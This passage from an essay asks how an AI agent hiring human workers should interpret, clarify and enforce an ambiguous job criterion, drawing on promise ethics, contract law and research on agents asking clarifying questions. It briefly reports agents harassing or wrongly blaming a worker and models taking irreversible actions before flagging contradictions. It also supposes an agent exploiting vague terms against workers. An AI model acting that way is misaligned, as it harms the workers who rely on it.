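The philosopher T. M. Scanlon explains what people morally owe to those whose expectations they have shaped. He tests a principle by asking whether anyone could reasonably reject it as a general rule for behaviour. Pomona College's *Criticism of Hume on Promises* (2023) lists the four principles he arrives at, and *Scanlon's Principle M* (Lee, 2010) quotes the simplest in full. It forbids getting someone to act by letting them expect a return that one does not intend to give, when they will foreseeably suffer a significant loss. A principal who planned from the start to reject the labels would break this rule.

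The principle of due care covers honest mistakes. If an administrator has good reason to believe that people could lose a lot by relying on what they expect it to do, it must take care not to give them reasonable but false expectations. Posting "95% accurate" without naming a unit probably falls short of due care.

The principle of loss prevention applies if the administrator created the expectation intentionally or carelessly and has good reason to believe that the other person will suffer a significant loss if it acts differently. The administrator must then take reasonable steps to prevent the loss, by doing what the person expects, warning them in time or compensating them.

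The principle of fidelity is stricter. It has six conditions, which Thomsen (2011), in *Providing Assurance on Scanlon's Account of Promises*, quotes in full. In the photo job they would be:

1. The administrator, acting freely and understanding its situation, intentionally leads the worker to expect payment for work that meets the criterion, unless the worker agrees otherwise.
2. It knows that the worker wants to be sure of this.
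3. It is trying to give that assurance and has good reason to think it has succeeded.
4. The worker knows that the administrator has these beliefs and intentions.
5. The administrator intends the worker to know this, and knows that the worker does.
6. The worker knows that the administrator has this knowledge and intention.

If all six conditions hold, the administrator must pay unless the worker releases it or a special justification applies. Scanlon argues that people have strong reasons to want this assurance, mainly because they want the promised thing to happen, not just to feel calm about it. The burden on the promisor is small, because anyone who doesn't want to be bound can say they might change their mind.

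Whether a warning is enough therefore depends on what the administrator led the worker to expect. If the posting clearly said "95% of labels" and the principal now wants to count photos, fidelity applies, and neither a warning nor $1,200 in compensation replaces the promised $2,000 unless the worker agrees. If the posting was ambiguous and the agent sincerely meant photos, the agent never intentionally assured the worker that it would count labels. Due care and loss prevention then fit the case better, and a warning might be enough if it comes before labelling starts. A later warning would probably have to include compensation for the hours already worked.

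The duty of fidelity applies even when nobody has relied on the promise. Scanlon's example is a man who asks someone to promise not to reveal an embarrassing secret, although he would have behaved no differently without the promise. So an administrator who has given a firm assurance is not automatically free of it just because nobody has started work.

David Hume, as Liberman (2020) summarises him, thought people have reason to keep promises because breaking them damages their reputation. John Rawls thought breaking a promise takes unfair advantage of a valuable social practice. This kind of view explains why one agent's broken promise matters to everyone else in a marketplace, since workers may stop trusting its postings. It explains less well why this particular worker has the main complaint and can release the administrator from the promise. Scanlon also points to cases where someone tricks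 a stranger into helping by letting them expect a favour in return. That seems wrong even if nobody has promised anything and the two share no convention.

Critics reply that Scanlon's account is circular. A promise is supposed to bind because it gives assurance, but it seems to give assurance only because it binds. Scanlon answers that a promisor first shows that they take seriously the separate wrong of misleading people about their intentions, so the listener can infer that they intend to act. The critics whom Thomsen discusses do not think this gives the right kind of assurance, and a person can sincerely intend something and later change their mind. Thomsen tries to repair the account by adding the promisor's moral regard for what the other person expects.

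This dispute doesn't affect the duty to prevent losses, because that duty comes from having misled someone and doesn't depend on any theory of promising. The dispute matters more when an administrator wants to compensate people instead of keeping a clear promise. Even then, the practice view leaves little to dispute in a marketplace that already has postings, acceptances and escrow.

### Whose promise is it?

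Scanlon's conditions refer to knowledge and intentions, and it is unclear whether an AI agent has either in the required sense. For a worker who wants to be paid, the more practical question is whether the agent's words bind the person or company it acts for.

The best-known decision so far concerns Air Canada's chatbot. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked it about bereavement fares. It replied that passengers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. The reply linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt bought two tickets for C$1,630.36, and the airline refused the refund.

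In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected what it took to be the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88, the difference between the price Moffatt paid for the two flights and the reduced fare, plus interest and fees.

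The tribunal based the award on negligent misrepresentation, not contract. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that it carelessly made a misleading statement, and that reasonable reliance on the statement caused a loss. The tribunal said it was restoring the position Moffatt would have been in without the false statement, which is how reliance damages are measured. But the award also gave Moffatt the fare the chatbot had described, as expectation damages would.

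Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, calls the decision an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, calls it low-level, with a rather superficial analysis. Air Canada also made the case easy to decide by failing to supply the contract terms it relied on. Still, the reasoning would apply to an agent that tells a worker "we count each label separately" when a linked guide bases the count on whole photos.

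Older American statutes deal directly with automated agreements. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, under which electronic agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed their actions or the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 stops courts from rejecting a contract merely because an electronic agent helped to form it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind. Neither statute requires the program to have a mind, but the E-SIGN condition leaves open when an action is attributable.

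A principal might object that a contract requires someone who intends to be bound, that the model cannot intend this, and that the principal never saw the posting. JURIST raises the same difficulty about RentAHuman.

The usual reply is the objective theory of agreement, which goes by what a reasonable reader would understand, not what anyone privately thought. Davis reproduces section 24 of the Restatement, which defines an offer as a show of willingness that justifies another person in thinking their assent will conclude the bargain. The judges in *Carlill* likewise read the advertisement as the public would. A vending machine has no intentions either, but its owner still can't take a customer's money and withhold the chocolate.

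This answers the objection about intention but does not identify who made the offer. Suppose a principal told its agent to spend no more than $1,000, and the agent posted an offer of $2,000. Under ordinary agency law, the principal can be bound by that offer if its own conduct gave the worker good reason to think the agent had authority to make it. Giving the agent a company account with money in escrow might be enough.

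Two of the Restatement's examples in Open Casebook show that a principal's approval can affect who is liable and for how much. In one, a distributor mistakenly tells a would-be dealer that a radio manufacturer has accepted their application. The dealer spends $1,150 preparing, and the distributor owes that sum but not the lost profit on the promised radios. In the other, the distributor gives the false information deliberately, with the manufacturer's approval, and makes the dealer buy a former dealer's assets. The manufacturer owes both the expenses and the profit. An administrator should therefore record which terms its principal approved.

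A principal can also avoid making an offer too early. Under section 26, a posting is not an offer if readers know, or have reason to know, that there is no deal until the principal confirms. A worker who starts before the confirmation has a weaker claim.

### What has happened on RentAHuman

The WIRED reporter Reece Rogers tried to find work on the marketplace in February 2026. According to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*, he accepted a job putting up flyers for 50 cents each and took a cab to collect them. The contact changed the meeting point during the ride. When Rogers got there, he learned that the flyers were not ready and that he should come back in the afternoon. He earned nothing in two days on the platform.

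Rogers had not put up any flyers, so he had no restitution claim. His reliance interest was the fare and his time, and his expectation interest was the pay for the flyers minus the cost of putting them up. Travelling to collect the flyers looks more like preparation than performance, so section 45 probably would not have helped him. Section 90 fits better, because whoever gave him the address should have expected him to go there.

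The Decoder does not identify the contact as an AI or a person, but an AI agent seems to have managed another job Rogers applied for, which offered $110 for delivering flowers to the AI company Anthropic. Wilkins reports in *Man Lets AI Rent His Body* that Rogers got the job almost at once, then had second thoughts when he learned it was a marketing stunt for an AI start-up. The agent sent ten follow-up messages, some only 30 minutes apart, asking whether he had delivered the flowers. It seems to have treated his application as a commitment, so an administrator can also misjudge whether it is entitled to rely on a worker.

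It is uncertain how many RentAHuman jobs an AI has really run. *The AI story that was too good to be true* (Artificial Studio, 2026), a software vendor's summary of an investigation by the German newspaper *Die Zeit*, reports that every profile showed zero bookings in platform data a researcher downloaded in February. Three people who said a bot had hired them admitted they had contacted it first, and their deals took place outside the platform. *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* (Becher, 2026), however, gives a co-founder's figure of more than 5,500 completed jobs by March. The later date might explain some of the difference, but the co-founder has an interest in reporting a high figure. Becher also relays Rogers's impression that human founders were micromanaging supposedly autonomous bots.

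A job from March 2026 shows how people and software can share the administrator's role. An agent called Lobsty Klawfman, running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, hired a man in Mexico for $270 to release a lobster into the sea. Wilkins, in *Why Does Every Case of AI Hiring a Human Feel Like a ...*, describes how the agent publicly complained that he had sent photographs when they had discussed video. He then posted underwater footage. The agent's anonymous operators said it had thought of the job and made almost all the decisions, but that it could not see photos or video. They had told it the footage did not show the moment of release, and it had complained to the worker on that basis.

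The worker said he had spent two days on the job without being paid. The agent wrote that the money had left escrow, and the operators said they had sent it but the platform might have failed. Even if the agent wrote every term itself, people supplied the facts it used to judge whether the worker had met those terms. To settle a dispute like this, someone would need the original agreement about video, the footage, the operators' description of it and the payment record.

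## Deciding whether to ask, whom and when

An agent that finds its criteria unclear can guess what they mean or ask someone. Asking takes time and somebody's attention, while a wrong guess can waste days of a performer's work. The agent has to weigh these drawbacks, preferably before anyone starts work.

### When a question is worth its cost

Let *p* be the chance that the agent's best guess is wrong, *L* the loss if people act on the wrong guess, and *C* the cost of asking. If the reply would settle the matter, the agent should ask whenever

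*p* × *L* > *C*

Suppose a worker has accepted the photo job but has not started labelling when the agent notices that "95% accurate" can be read two ways. The agent is 70% sure that the principal means 95% of labels. If it gives the worker that reading and is wrong, the worker may spend 60 hours, worth $1,200, on labels that fail the principal's standard. Interrupting the principal and delaying the job to ask would cost $30 in total. The expected loss from guessing is 0.3 × $1,200, or $360, so the agent should ask.

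The agent could justify staying silent only if *p* were below *C*/*L*. In this case *C*/*L* is $30/$1,200, or 2.5%, so the agent would need to be at least 97.5% sure. If ten workers are each about to do a job of this size, $12,000 is at risk. If the delay still costs $30 in total, the agent needs to be 99.75% sure. But if each worker loses $30 by waiting, the delay costs $300 and the threshold returns to 97.5%. This is a reason to ask before announcing a job, when nobody is waiting yet.

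The worker bears the $1,200 loss in this example, and the principal bears most of the $30. An agent that counted only its principal's money would have little reason to ask, and might prefer the ambiguity, since the principal could get 5,000 labels for free. The rule protects the worker only if the agent includes the worker's losses in *L*.

Replies are not always right. If a hurried principal gives the wrong answer one time in ten, asking reduces the chance of error from 30% to 10%, so the question is worth 0.2 × $1,200, or $240. Sometimes the worker can also satisfy both readings. If ten extra hours of checking, costing $200, would make nearly every photo fully correct, that is better than guessing but costs much more than asking a $30 question. It becomes a good option when nobody replies.

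Asking also becomes less useful as the work proceeds. Halfway through the labelling, an answer can save the remaining 30 hours, so the expected saving is about $180, plus whatever the worker can salvage by rechecking finished photos. After delivery, an answer can't recover any of the hours worked. An agent that asks during the work should tell the worker about the doubt immediately, without waiting for the reply, because every further hour of labelling puts another $20 at risk.

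Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, adopt the same principle for agents that carry out long tasks. They count three drawbacks of asking: interruption, delay and the user's loss of confidence in an agent that asks too much. However, they study the benefits and drawbacks separately and leave combining them in one calculation to future work.

### How agents estimate the value of a question

An agent seldom knows how likely its guess is to be right. Researchers have developed several ways to estimate how uncertain an agent is and how much asking a question would help.

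One is **expected information gain**. It uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when the agent is sure and one bit when two possibilities are equally likely. For the 70–30 split in the photo job, the entropy is about 0.88 bits. The expected gain from a question is the entropy before asking minus the average entropy after the reply:

gain = *H*(goal | conversation) − average over replies of *H*(goal | conversation, question, reply)

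Asking "Do you count labels or whole photos?" would gain the full 0.88 bits of information if the reply were reliable. Asking "How accurate should the work be?" would probably get the reply "95%", which would add no information.

The exact calculation is impractical when users could want almost anything and reply in any words. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a substitute to train a model to ask questions. Each simulated user has a known goal, and a language model estimates the probability of a written description of that goal before and after the exchange. The reward is the increase in the description's average log probability per token (a word or part of a word). If the description were a single token and its probability rose from 30% to 90%, the reward would be the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. Asking nothing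 gives a reward of zero. The simulated user reveals details only in response to specific questions, because otherwise the model could earn rewards with vague ones.

On tau-bench, a customer-service benchmark, questions from the trained model raised the agent's average success rate across retail and airline tasks from 15.4% to 17.8%. That is a difference of only three or four tasks out of 165. The same model without training asked about three times as many questions and lowered the success rate slightly, to 14.9%. Across five agents, the trained model improved success by 3.7% on average.

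**Counterfactual information gain** measures how much a user's reply raises the log probability of the correct answer. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) uses it as the reward for the question that prompted the reply. A fixed copy of the model calculates the log probability with and without the reply in the conversation, so the measure stays stable while the model being trained changes.

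This reward teaches a model to ask useful questions but doesn't encourage it to ask. Li and colleagues therefore add a second reward, which gives the model 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous query and subtracts 0.3 for failing to ask about one or for asking about a clear one. Answering a clear query directly earns no bonus. On questions about financial tables, the trained model asked for clarification on 87% of ambiguous queries and 26% of clear ones. A model trained without the second reward asked for clarification on only 17% of the ambiguous ones.

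One user wanted "the operating loss carryforward amount" from a table covering two years. A model that was only prompted to ask questions asked for more context, received the same request again and gave a wrong figure. A model trained to ask questions asked which period the user meant and answered correctly.

A third method separates uncertainty about the request from uncertainty about the action. An agent checking photo labels may be unsure whether "accurate" in the request refers to the labels or the photos, or unsure whether a blurred shape is a chair. The principal can resolve the first doubt but may know no more than the agent about the second. A single confidence score would not distinguish them. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) instructs the agent to score separately, at each step, how incomplete the request is (from 0 to 1) and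 how confident it is in its next action. The agent must ask when the incompleteness score reaches 0.5.

Matsnev tested five models on shopping and household tasks, half of which lacked a necessary detail. The measure was F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when an agent misses necessary questions or asks unnecessary ones. Separating the two kinds of uncertainty raised F1 by about 0.28 on average compared with using a single confidence score, but average success across all the benchmarks fell slightly, from 28.6% to 27.0%. GPT-5.1 was overconfident on every benchmark, and on the shopping tasks it asked a question in only about 11% of the cases that needed one.

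These methods estimate uncertainty but ignore the stakes. A 70–30 doubt about the name of an output folder also has an entropy of 0.88 bits, though a wrong guess would do almost no harm. A fixed threshold ignores the stakes too. In the photo job, a question is justified at a 2.5% chance of error with one worker, but at 0.25% with ten. An administrator could use any of these methods to estimate *p*, but would still have to find out how much the performers could lose.

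### What asking recovers

Pu and colleagues measured how much agents gain by asking. They took tasks that agents could already make good progress on, used a language model to delete one or two pieces of information, and ran agents on the altered versions. Every attempt failed on some tasks, while on others the results varied or the agents reliably worked out what was missing. The final set has 285 altered tasks in office work, coding and the use of software tools. Agents could question a simulated user, a language model that knew the missing information and answered only questions about it.

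The table gives the results for 100 tool-use tasks. A model succeeded on a task if at least one of its three attempts did. Success rates on the original, complete tasks were between 87% and 100%.

| Model | Attempts in which it asked | Success when it could not ask | Success when it could ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 47% | 78% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42% | 74% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 46% | 72% |
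| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44% | 65% |

Asking recovered much, but not all, of the loss. The models differed more on the coding tasks, where GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of attempts and improved from 69% to 91%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% and stayed at 79%.

The researchers then changed what they told Sonnet 4.5 about the user's time. It asked 266 questions over 300 attempts when told that the user was sitting beside it and waiting to help, but only 124 when told that the user was a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure. Its average score for partial progress fell from 64.9% to 56.0%. So a principal who tells its agent not to disturb it will probably get fewer questions, although a mistake would harm the worker just as much as before. In the rule, the instruction raises *C* but leaves *L* unchanged, so the agent still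 has to compare the two rather than simply become more reluctant to ask.

These tasks lack information, whereas the photo job's "95% accurate" has two complete readings. Pu and colleagues deliberately left out that kind of ambiguity. They did find that replacing a detail with vague words such as "the file" could cause agents more trouble than deleting it, because the agents often made a confident wrong assumption. The ambiguity in the photo criterion may be even harder to notice, since the percentage makes the criterion look precise.

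Asking more questions does not necessarily recover more information. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained CLARITI, a small model, to write questions for a coding agent to ask users. They rewarded it for questions that were specific to the task, that a user could answer, that the task description had not already answered, and that asked for the kinds of information most strongly associated with success. Error messages ranked highest among these kinds of information.

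The test used 250 software problems with details removed. The coding agent solved 22.4% with no questions, 35.6% with an average of 5.1 questions from GPT-5, and 36.8% with an average of 3.0 from CLARITI. With the complete descriptions, it solved 41.6%. The difference between GPT-5 and CLARITI is only three problems, so the result is best read as equal success, with 41% fewer questions from CLARITI.

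When the researchers left out the reward for questions that users could answer, success fell to 24.4%. Someone reporting a fault can usually copy an error message but seldom knows the order in which the program's internal parts run. Similarly, an agent running the photo job should ask, "If one of a photo's five labels is wrong, do the other four still count?", which is easier to answer than a question about the denominator of an accuracy metric. Even so, the full descriptions contained answers to only about 37% of CLARITI's questions, so an agent should decide in advance what it will do if it gets no useful reply.

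### Agents that do not notice

An agent can ask only about a problem it has noticed. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied agents that search the web and write long reports. The team collected 176 pairs of queries in which a researcher had added information after an unsatisfactory first answer. The additions mostly concerned the question's scope, technical terms and preferences about the answer. The team then removed the same kinds of detail from queries in three existing benchmarks and sorted the responses by whether the agent asked the user, stated an assumption and went ahead, or gave no sign of noticing that anything was missing.

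On the queries that had lost the most detail, GPT-5.4 with search tools asked for clarification in 13% to 18% of cases, depending on the benchmark. It stated an assumption in 8% to 33% of cases and missed the problem in 55% to 74%. The other two agents, DR Tulu and Tongyi DeepResearch, asked in no more than 2% of cases and missed the problem in 48% to 93%.

Scores for meeting the original request fell by 26% to 65%, yet the cited documents supported the agents' claims about as often as before. One user wanted to know about a drug for bleeding after tonsil surgery. When the query no longer mentioned the surgery, DR Tulu wrote mainly about coughing up blood, and its score halved. Such a report looks sound to anyone who checks its citations, so that check is a poor way to discover that an agent has misread the request.

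Stating an assumption did not protect the quality of the answers. For three of the four kinds of omission, agents that stated one lost more quality than agents that noticed nothing. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may notice mainly the worst omissions. If so, the comparison does not show that stating an assumption does harm. In the photo job, a stated assumption such as "We will count each label separately" could help considerably if the worker saw it before starting, because the worker could then plan. But it would also give the worker something new to rely on, and the agent would still not know whether the principal agreed.

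*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark of 263 pairs of tasks to test whether agents can tell when to hold back. In each pair, the agent should go ahead with one task and refuse or ask about the other, which differs in a single detail, such as an ambiguous instruction or a conflict between two records. A pair counts only if the agent handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

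The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of pairs right. On average, the models acted correctly in 80.6% of the tasks where they should act, but held back in only 59.1% of those where they should not. For ambiguous instructions, the best model got 53.3% of pairs right. Models released since then may do better, although models that improved at doing tasks did not reliably improve at holding back.

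The models were no more cautious before taking an action that would change something, such as sending money, than before writing a report. Seven of them cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. An administrator that rejects a delivery and only then asks what the criterion meant would be making the same mistake. In tasks where the problem appeared only during the work, 74% of the failures occurred after the agent had seen the warning sign in a tool's output.

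### Agents that ask too often

Asking too often can be just as damaging. When Li and colleagues made an untrained model ask a question before every answer, it scored 0.18 on the financial tables, compared with 0.31 when it answered immediately. The score measures how well the model's words matched the correct answer.

Even a selective agent can ask mostly unnecessary questions if few requests are unclear. About 16% of queries in the financial dataset are ambiguous. Out of 1,000 queries, Li and colleagues' trained model would ask about roughly 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones and 218 of the 840 clear ones, so about six in ten of its questions would be unnecessary.

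Pu and colleagues used a language model to review the questions in their experiment. It judged that GPT-5.2 asked too much in 38% of its attempts that included a question, compared with 8% for Gemini 3 Flash. Flash asked too little in 31% of its attempts, and GPT-5.2 did so in 21%. An agent can therefore ask too much about minor details and still miss the point that matters. For one problem in the CLARITI experiment, GPT-5 produced only questions that the user could not have answered, while CLARITI asked nothing.

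An administrator has a further reason to limit questions, because each one about a published criterion gives the principal another chance to change its mind. Asking about wording that is already clear may therefore create a dispute. Checking the posting, its attachments and the records of earlier jobs first takes little effort and often makes the question unnecessary.

### When other people depend on the answer

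Most of these experiments involve one agent and one simulated user, who knows what they want, replies truthfully and is the only person a mistake can affect. The experiments show that agents often need to ask and can benefit from the answers, but they provide little evidence about how an agent should behave when the answer also matters to workers or traders.

An agent deciding whom to ask should first consider what it wants to find out. It can ask the principal what the principal wants, and it can ask performers how they read the criterion and what they have already done because of it. To learn how an ordinary reader would understand the criterion's wording, it can ask somebody with no stake in the outcome.

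The agent should then give the answer to every performer at the same time. Suppose two people are labelling separate batches of photos, and one asks whether a single wrong label makes the whole photo count as wrong. If the agent says "yes" only to the worker who asked, that worker can check every photo twice, while the other delivers labels that are 97% correct and fails. In a prediction market, anyone who gets a private answer can profit by trading before everyone else learns how the contract will pay.

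This is a long-standing practice in public tenders, where a buyer that answers one bidder's question about the requirements normally sends the question and answer to all the bidders, without naming the one who asked. An agent can do the same by adding both to the posting, with the time and a new version number, and notifying everyone who has accepted the job. Leaving out the name matters because a question can reveal how a performer plans to do the work. People who read the posting and declined the job are harder to reach, but they can see the answer if the posting stays public.

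Telling everyone at the same time does not, however, turn a revision into a clarification.

### Asking after the results are known

Once the principal knows that the labels pass when judged per label but fail when judged per photo, it has a $2,000 stake in its answer. Even an honest principal may remember having meant whatever now suits it, so its reply can be much weaker evidence of what it originally meant.

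Suppose the agent starts with a 30% belief that the principal originally meant photos. Before the results are known, a principal asked what it meant reports this correctly 95% of the time. Afterwards, suppose that one who meant labels says "photos" half the time, while one who meant photos still says so 95% of the time. Bayes' rule, which combines the starting belief with the reliability of the reply, gives these figures:

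| When the agent asks | Chance it meant photos if it replies "photos" | Chance it meant photos if it replies "labels" |
|---|---|---|
| Before the results are known | 89% | 2% |
| After the results are known | 45% | 4% |

The reply "photos" was strong evidence before delivery, but afterwards it leaves the two readings almost equally likely. The reply "labels" is still convincing because it goes against the principal's interest. The same reasoning applies to the worker, who also has $2,000 at stake and will probably remember reading the criterion as per-label.

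An agent that notices the ambiguity only at delivery can still ask the principal about it before showing anyone the scores. To avoid misleading the principal, it can explain that a reply given before the scores are seen will carry more weight in a dispute. If the principal has already seen the results, the agent should ask for evidence from before the work began. If no reliable answer is available, the agent has to interpret the text itself or pass the decision to a neutral party.

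### What developers instruct their models to do

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec describing how it wants its models to behave. The October 2025 edition told the assistant to consider which actions were sensitive to assumptions about the user's goals, and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate. OpenAI (2025) has since replaced that edition. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* said that agents should fill in missing details on their own while carefully controlling side effects in the real world. For an administrator, those side effects include a worker wasting a week.

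OpenAI revised the document again on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* gives as a reason that models need good judgement in situations their instructions do not address. Care is one of the new edition's five core values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), it includes attending to the circumstances of those affected and doing work people can rely on. Models should also consider the foreseeable consequences of their actions. This description implies that an agent should consider the worker's 60 hours as well as the principal's $2,000, but it does not settle how much weight each deserves.

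Anthropic's equivalent, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, January 2026), asks Claude to behave as a conscientious professional would, which includes not harming or deceiving third parties on a principal's behalf. It also says that waiting for a person can cause long delays on long tasks, so Claude should look for ways to put a question to someone while continuing with other work. Claude should take particular care just before a potentially destructive action, when a pause is most likely to be worth the delay. For an administrator, that would mean pausing before it announces the criteria and again before it rejects finished work.

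Both companies thus tell their models to use judgement about when to ask, and to take some account of outsiders. How well that works depends partly on whether the guidance covers hard cases. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new edition similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, and complains that many of its new examples have overdetermined answers. A model learns little about hard cases from examples in which every consideration supports the same answer. The photo job is a hard case because the principal's wishes conflict with the worker's reliance.

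## Interpreting an unclear criterion after the work is done

Suppose the worker has delivered the labels, everyone knows that they score 97% under one meaning of "accurate" and 88% under the other, and nobody's memory of which was meant is reliable. The agent still has to decide whether the work passes. Courts face the same task with contracts, and Klass (2018) notes in *Interpretation and Construction in Contract Law* that they commonly start from the aim of enforcing what the parties intended. Under section 200 of the Restatement and its comments, set out in Open Casebook's *Interpretation*, that means the intention a party showed, not one it kept to itself.

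Sometimes a criterion doesn't cover what happened. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) describe the usual distinction between interpretation, which works out what the parties' words mean, and construction, which decides the legal result when the words don't address the situation. If the server goes down during the two-hour coding test, for example, the examiner has nothing to interpret. When a contract has a gap like this, a court supplies a reasonable term under section 204 of the Restatement. According to the official comment, that term should reflect community standards of fairness rather than a guess about what the parties would have agreed. Arbel and Hoffman think true gaps are rarer than lawyers assume, because language models given the rest of a contract recovered a hidden term nearly nine times in ten. In any case, deciding what "95% accurate" means is a problem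 of interpretation.

### The order of inquiry

The Restatement does not number its rules of interpretation, and judges move back and forth between them. An administrator can still work through them in a fixed order:

1. What do the words ordinarily mean? General usage governs unless something in the context points elsewhere. Technical words take their technical meaning when people use them within the technical field.
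2. What does the rest of the document show? The posting, the labelling guide and any scoring script count as one text. Specific terms outweigh general ones, and a reading that makes a term pointless or unreasonable loses to one that doesn't.
3. What was the purpose? It carries great weight if both sides shared it, or if one side had reason to know the other's.
4. What did the parties say to each other beforehand?
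5. How have they behaved under the terms? If one side has performed several times and the other, knowing what it was getting, never objected, that is often the best evidence of all. A single occasion doesn't count for this purpose, and neither does conduct that merely serves the interest of the person relying on it.
6. What do people in the trade mean by the words?
7. If the meaning is still open, which tie-breaking rule applies?

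When the answers conflict, the express terms take priority, followed by the parties' conduct under this contract, their conduct under earlier contracts, and then trade usage.

Two of the Restatement's illustrations show that the literal reading of a number can be the wrong one. In the first, a patent licence sets a royalty of 50 cents per 1,000 feet of pipe for an output of up to 5 million feet a year, and 30 cents for an output above that. Read literally, the lower rate would cover the whole output of a licensee who made 6 million feet, who would then owe $1,800, less than the $2,000 due on 4 million. The sensible reading applies the lower rate only to the feet above 5 million. In the second, a buyer orders horsemeat scraps with "minimum 50% protein", and both parties know that the trade treats 49.5% as 50%, so scraps at 49.5% pass even though the number looks exact.

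The third example is almost the same as the photo job. A bridge contractor is to be paid by the square yard of "concrete surface" in the deck, and the contract doesn't specify whether the sides and underside count. Estimates made before and after the contract was awarded covered only the top. If both parties shared that understanding, the contractor is paid only for the top.

### What is chicken?

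In *Frigaliment Importing Co. v. B.N.S. International Sales Corp.* (1960; full text on Open Casebook), a judge in New York took most of these steps to interpret the word "chicken" in a contract. A Swiss company had ordered frozen chicken in two sizes. The larger birds were stewing chickens, and the company sued, arguing that "chicken" meant a young bird fit for frying.

Judge Friendly found both meanings in the dictionary, so he turned to the contract. The buyer pointed out that the smaller birds had to be young, since old ones don't come in that size, and argued that the larger ones must be young too. Friendly disagreed, reasoning that an order for apples in two sizes does not require the same kind of apple in both. The contract also called for government-inspected birds, and the government's regulations listed stewing chickens as a class of chicken.

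The seller had asked the buyer's go-between what kind of chickens the buyer wanted, and said he answered "any kind of chickens". The buyer objected that the go-between had no authority to interpret its order. Friendly replied that the buyer could not rely on its cable to the go-between while disowning his explanation of it. A principal who lets an AI agent answer workers' questions about a posting is in much the same position as the buyer.

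Trade usage helped the buyer less than it had hoped. The seller was new to poultry, so the buyer had to show that the seller actually knew of the usage or that practically everyone did. One of the buyer's witnesses testified that "chicken" meant a broiler, a young bird, but he was careful to write "broiler" in his own deals. The price also weakened the buyer's case. The buyer had offered 33 cents a pound for the larger birds when young ones of that size cost 35 to 37 cents, and it could hardly have expected the seller to take a loss.

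Friendly ruled against the buyer without deciding what the buyer had meant. The seller's understanding matched one objective meaning of the word, and the buyer, which brought the claim, had the burden of proving the narrower one and failed to.

The burden of proof usually falls on whoever brings the claim, so the same evidence can produce opposite results depending on who sues. A worker suing for an unpaid $2,000 would have to show that the labels passed, while a principal who had paid in advance and wanted the money back would have to show that they failed. An agent that controls an escrow account in effect chooses between these positions when it decides what happens to the money if neither side can prove its case, so it should state that default in the posting.

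### When each side meant something different

When the evidence shows that the parties sincerely attached different meanings to the same words, the outcome under section 201 of the Restatement depends on what each knew, or had reason to know, about the other's meaning when they made the agreement. The worker's meaning prevails if the worker meant labels and had no reason to suspect anything else, while the agent had reason to know how the worker would read the phrase. The same rule can favour the principal. If the posting said that a shop would show customers all five labels beside each photo, a careful worker might have had reason to know that one bad label spoils the photo.

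A trial judge skipped this step in *Joyner v. Adams* (1987), a North Carolina case that Open Casebook also reproduces. A developer would owe a landowner extra rent unless he had prepared all of her property by a certain date. The landowner thought this required him at least to be ready to start constructing every building, while the developer thought it required lots with water and sewer lines, ready for building. The judge found that the two had meant different things, interpreted the wording against the developer because he had drafted it, and awarded the landowner $93,695.75. The appeal court sent the case back because the judge had made no finding about what either side had reason to know. The landowner could win only if the developer had reason to know her meaning and she had no reason to know his.

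If neither side had more reason than the other to know what the other meant, neither meaning binds. The standard example is *Raffles v. Wichelhaus*, which the Court of Exchequer decided in 1864. The buyers had agreed to take 125 bales of cotton arriving from Bombay on a ship called the *Peerless*. Two ships of that name were due to sail, one in October and one in December. The buyers said they had meant the October ship and refused the December cotton. The court ruled for them without giving reasons. The famous explanation, that the parties had never agreed on the same thing and so had no binding contract, comes from the buyers' barrister.

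Finding that the parties never agreed is tolerable when the cotton is still on the quay and the seller can find another buyer, but sixty hours of labelling are harder to undo. If the parties never agreed on what "accurate" meant, the worker has no claim to the $2,000 price, but the principal still has files worth $1,500 to it and can't fairly keep them without paying. An administrator should look hard for a difference in what the parties had reason to know before it concludes that there was no agreement.

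### Reading against the drafter

Under section 206 of the American Law Institute's *American Restatement 2nd of the Law of Contracts*, when two reasonable meanings remain, the preferred meaning is generally the one that works against the party who supplied the words. Lawyers call this rule *contra proferentem*. The court in *Joyner* explained that whoever chose the words has probably looked after their own interests, is more likely than the other party to have had reason to know that the words were uncertain, and may even have left them obscure on purpose.

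All three apply to an agent that writes a job posting on its own. The worker can accept or decline the job but can't edit the sentence, while the agent could easily have added "per label". Without a rule like this, the principal would also profit from vague wording.

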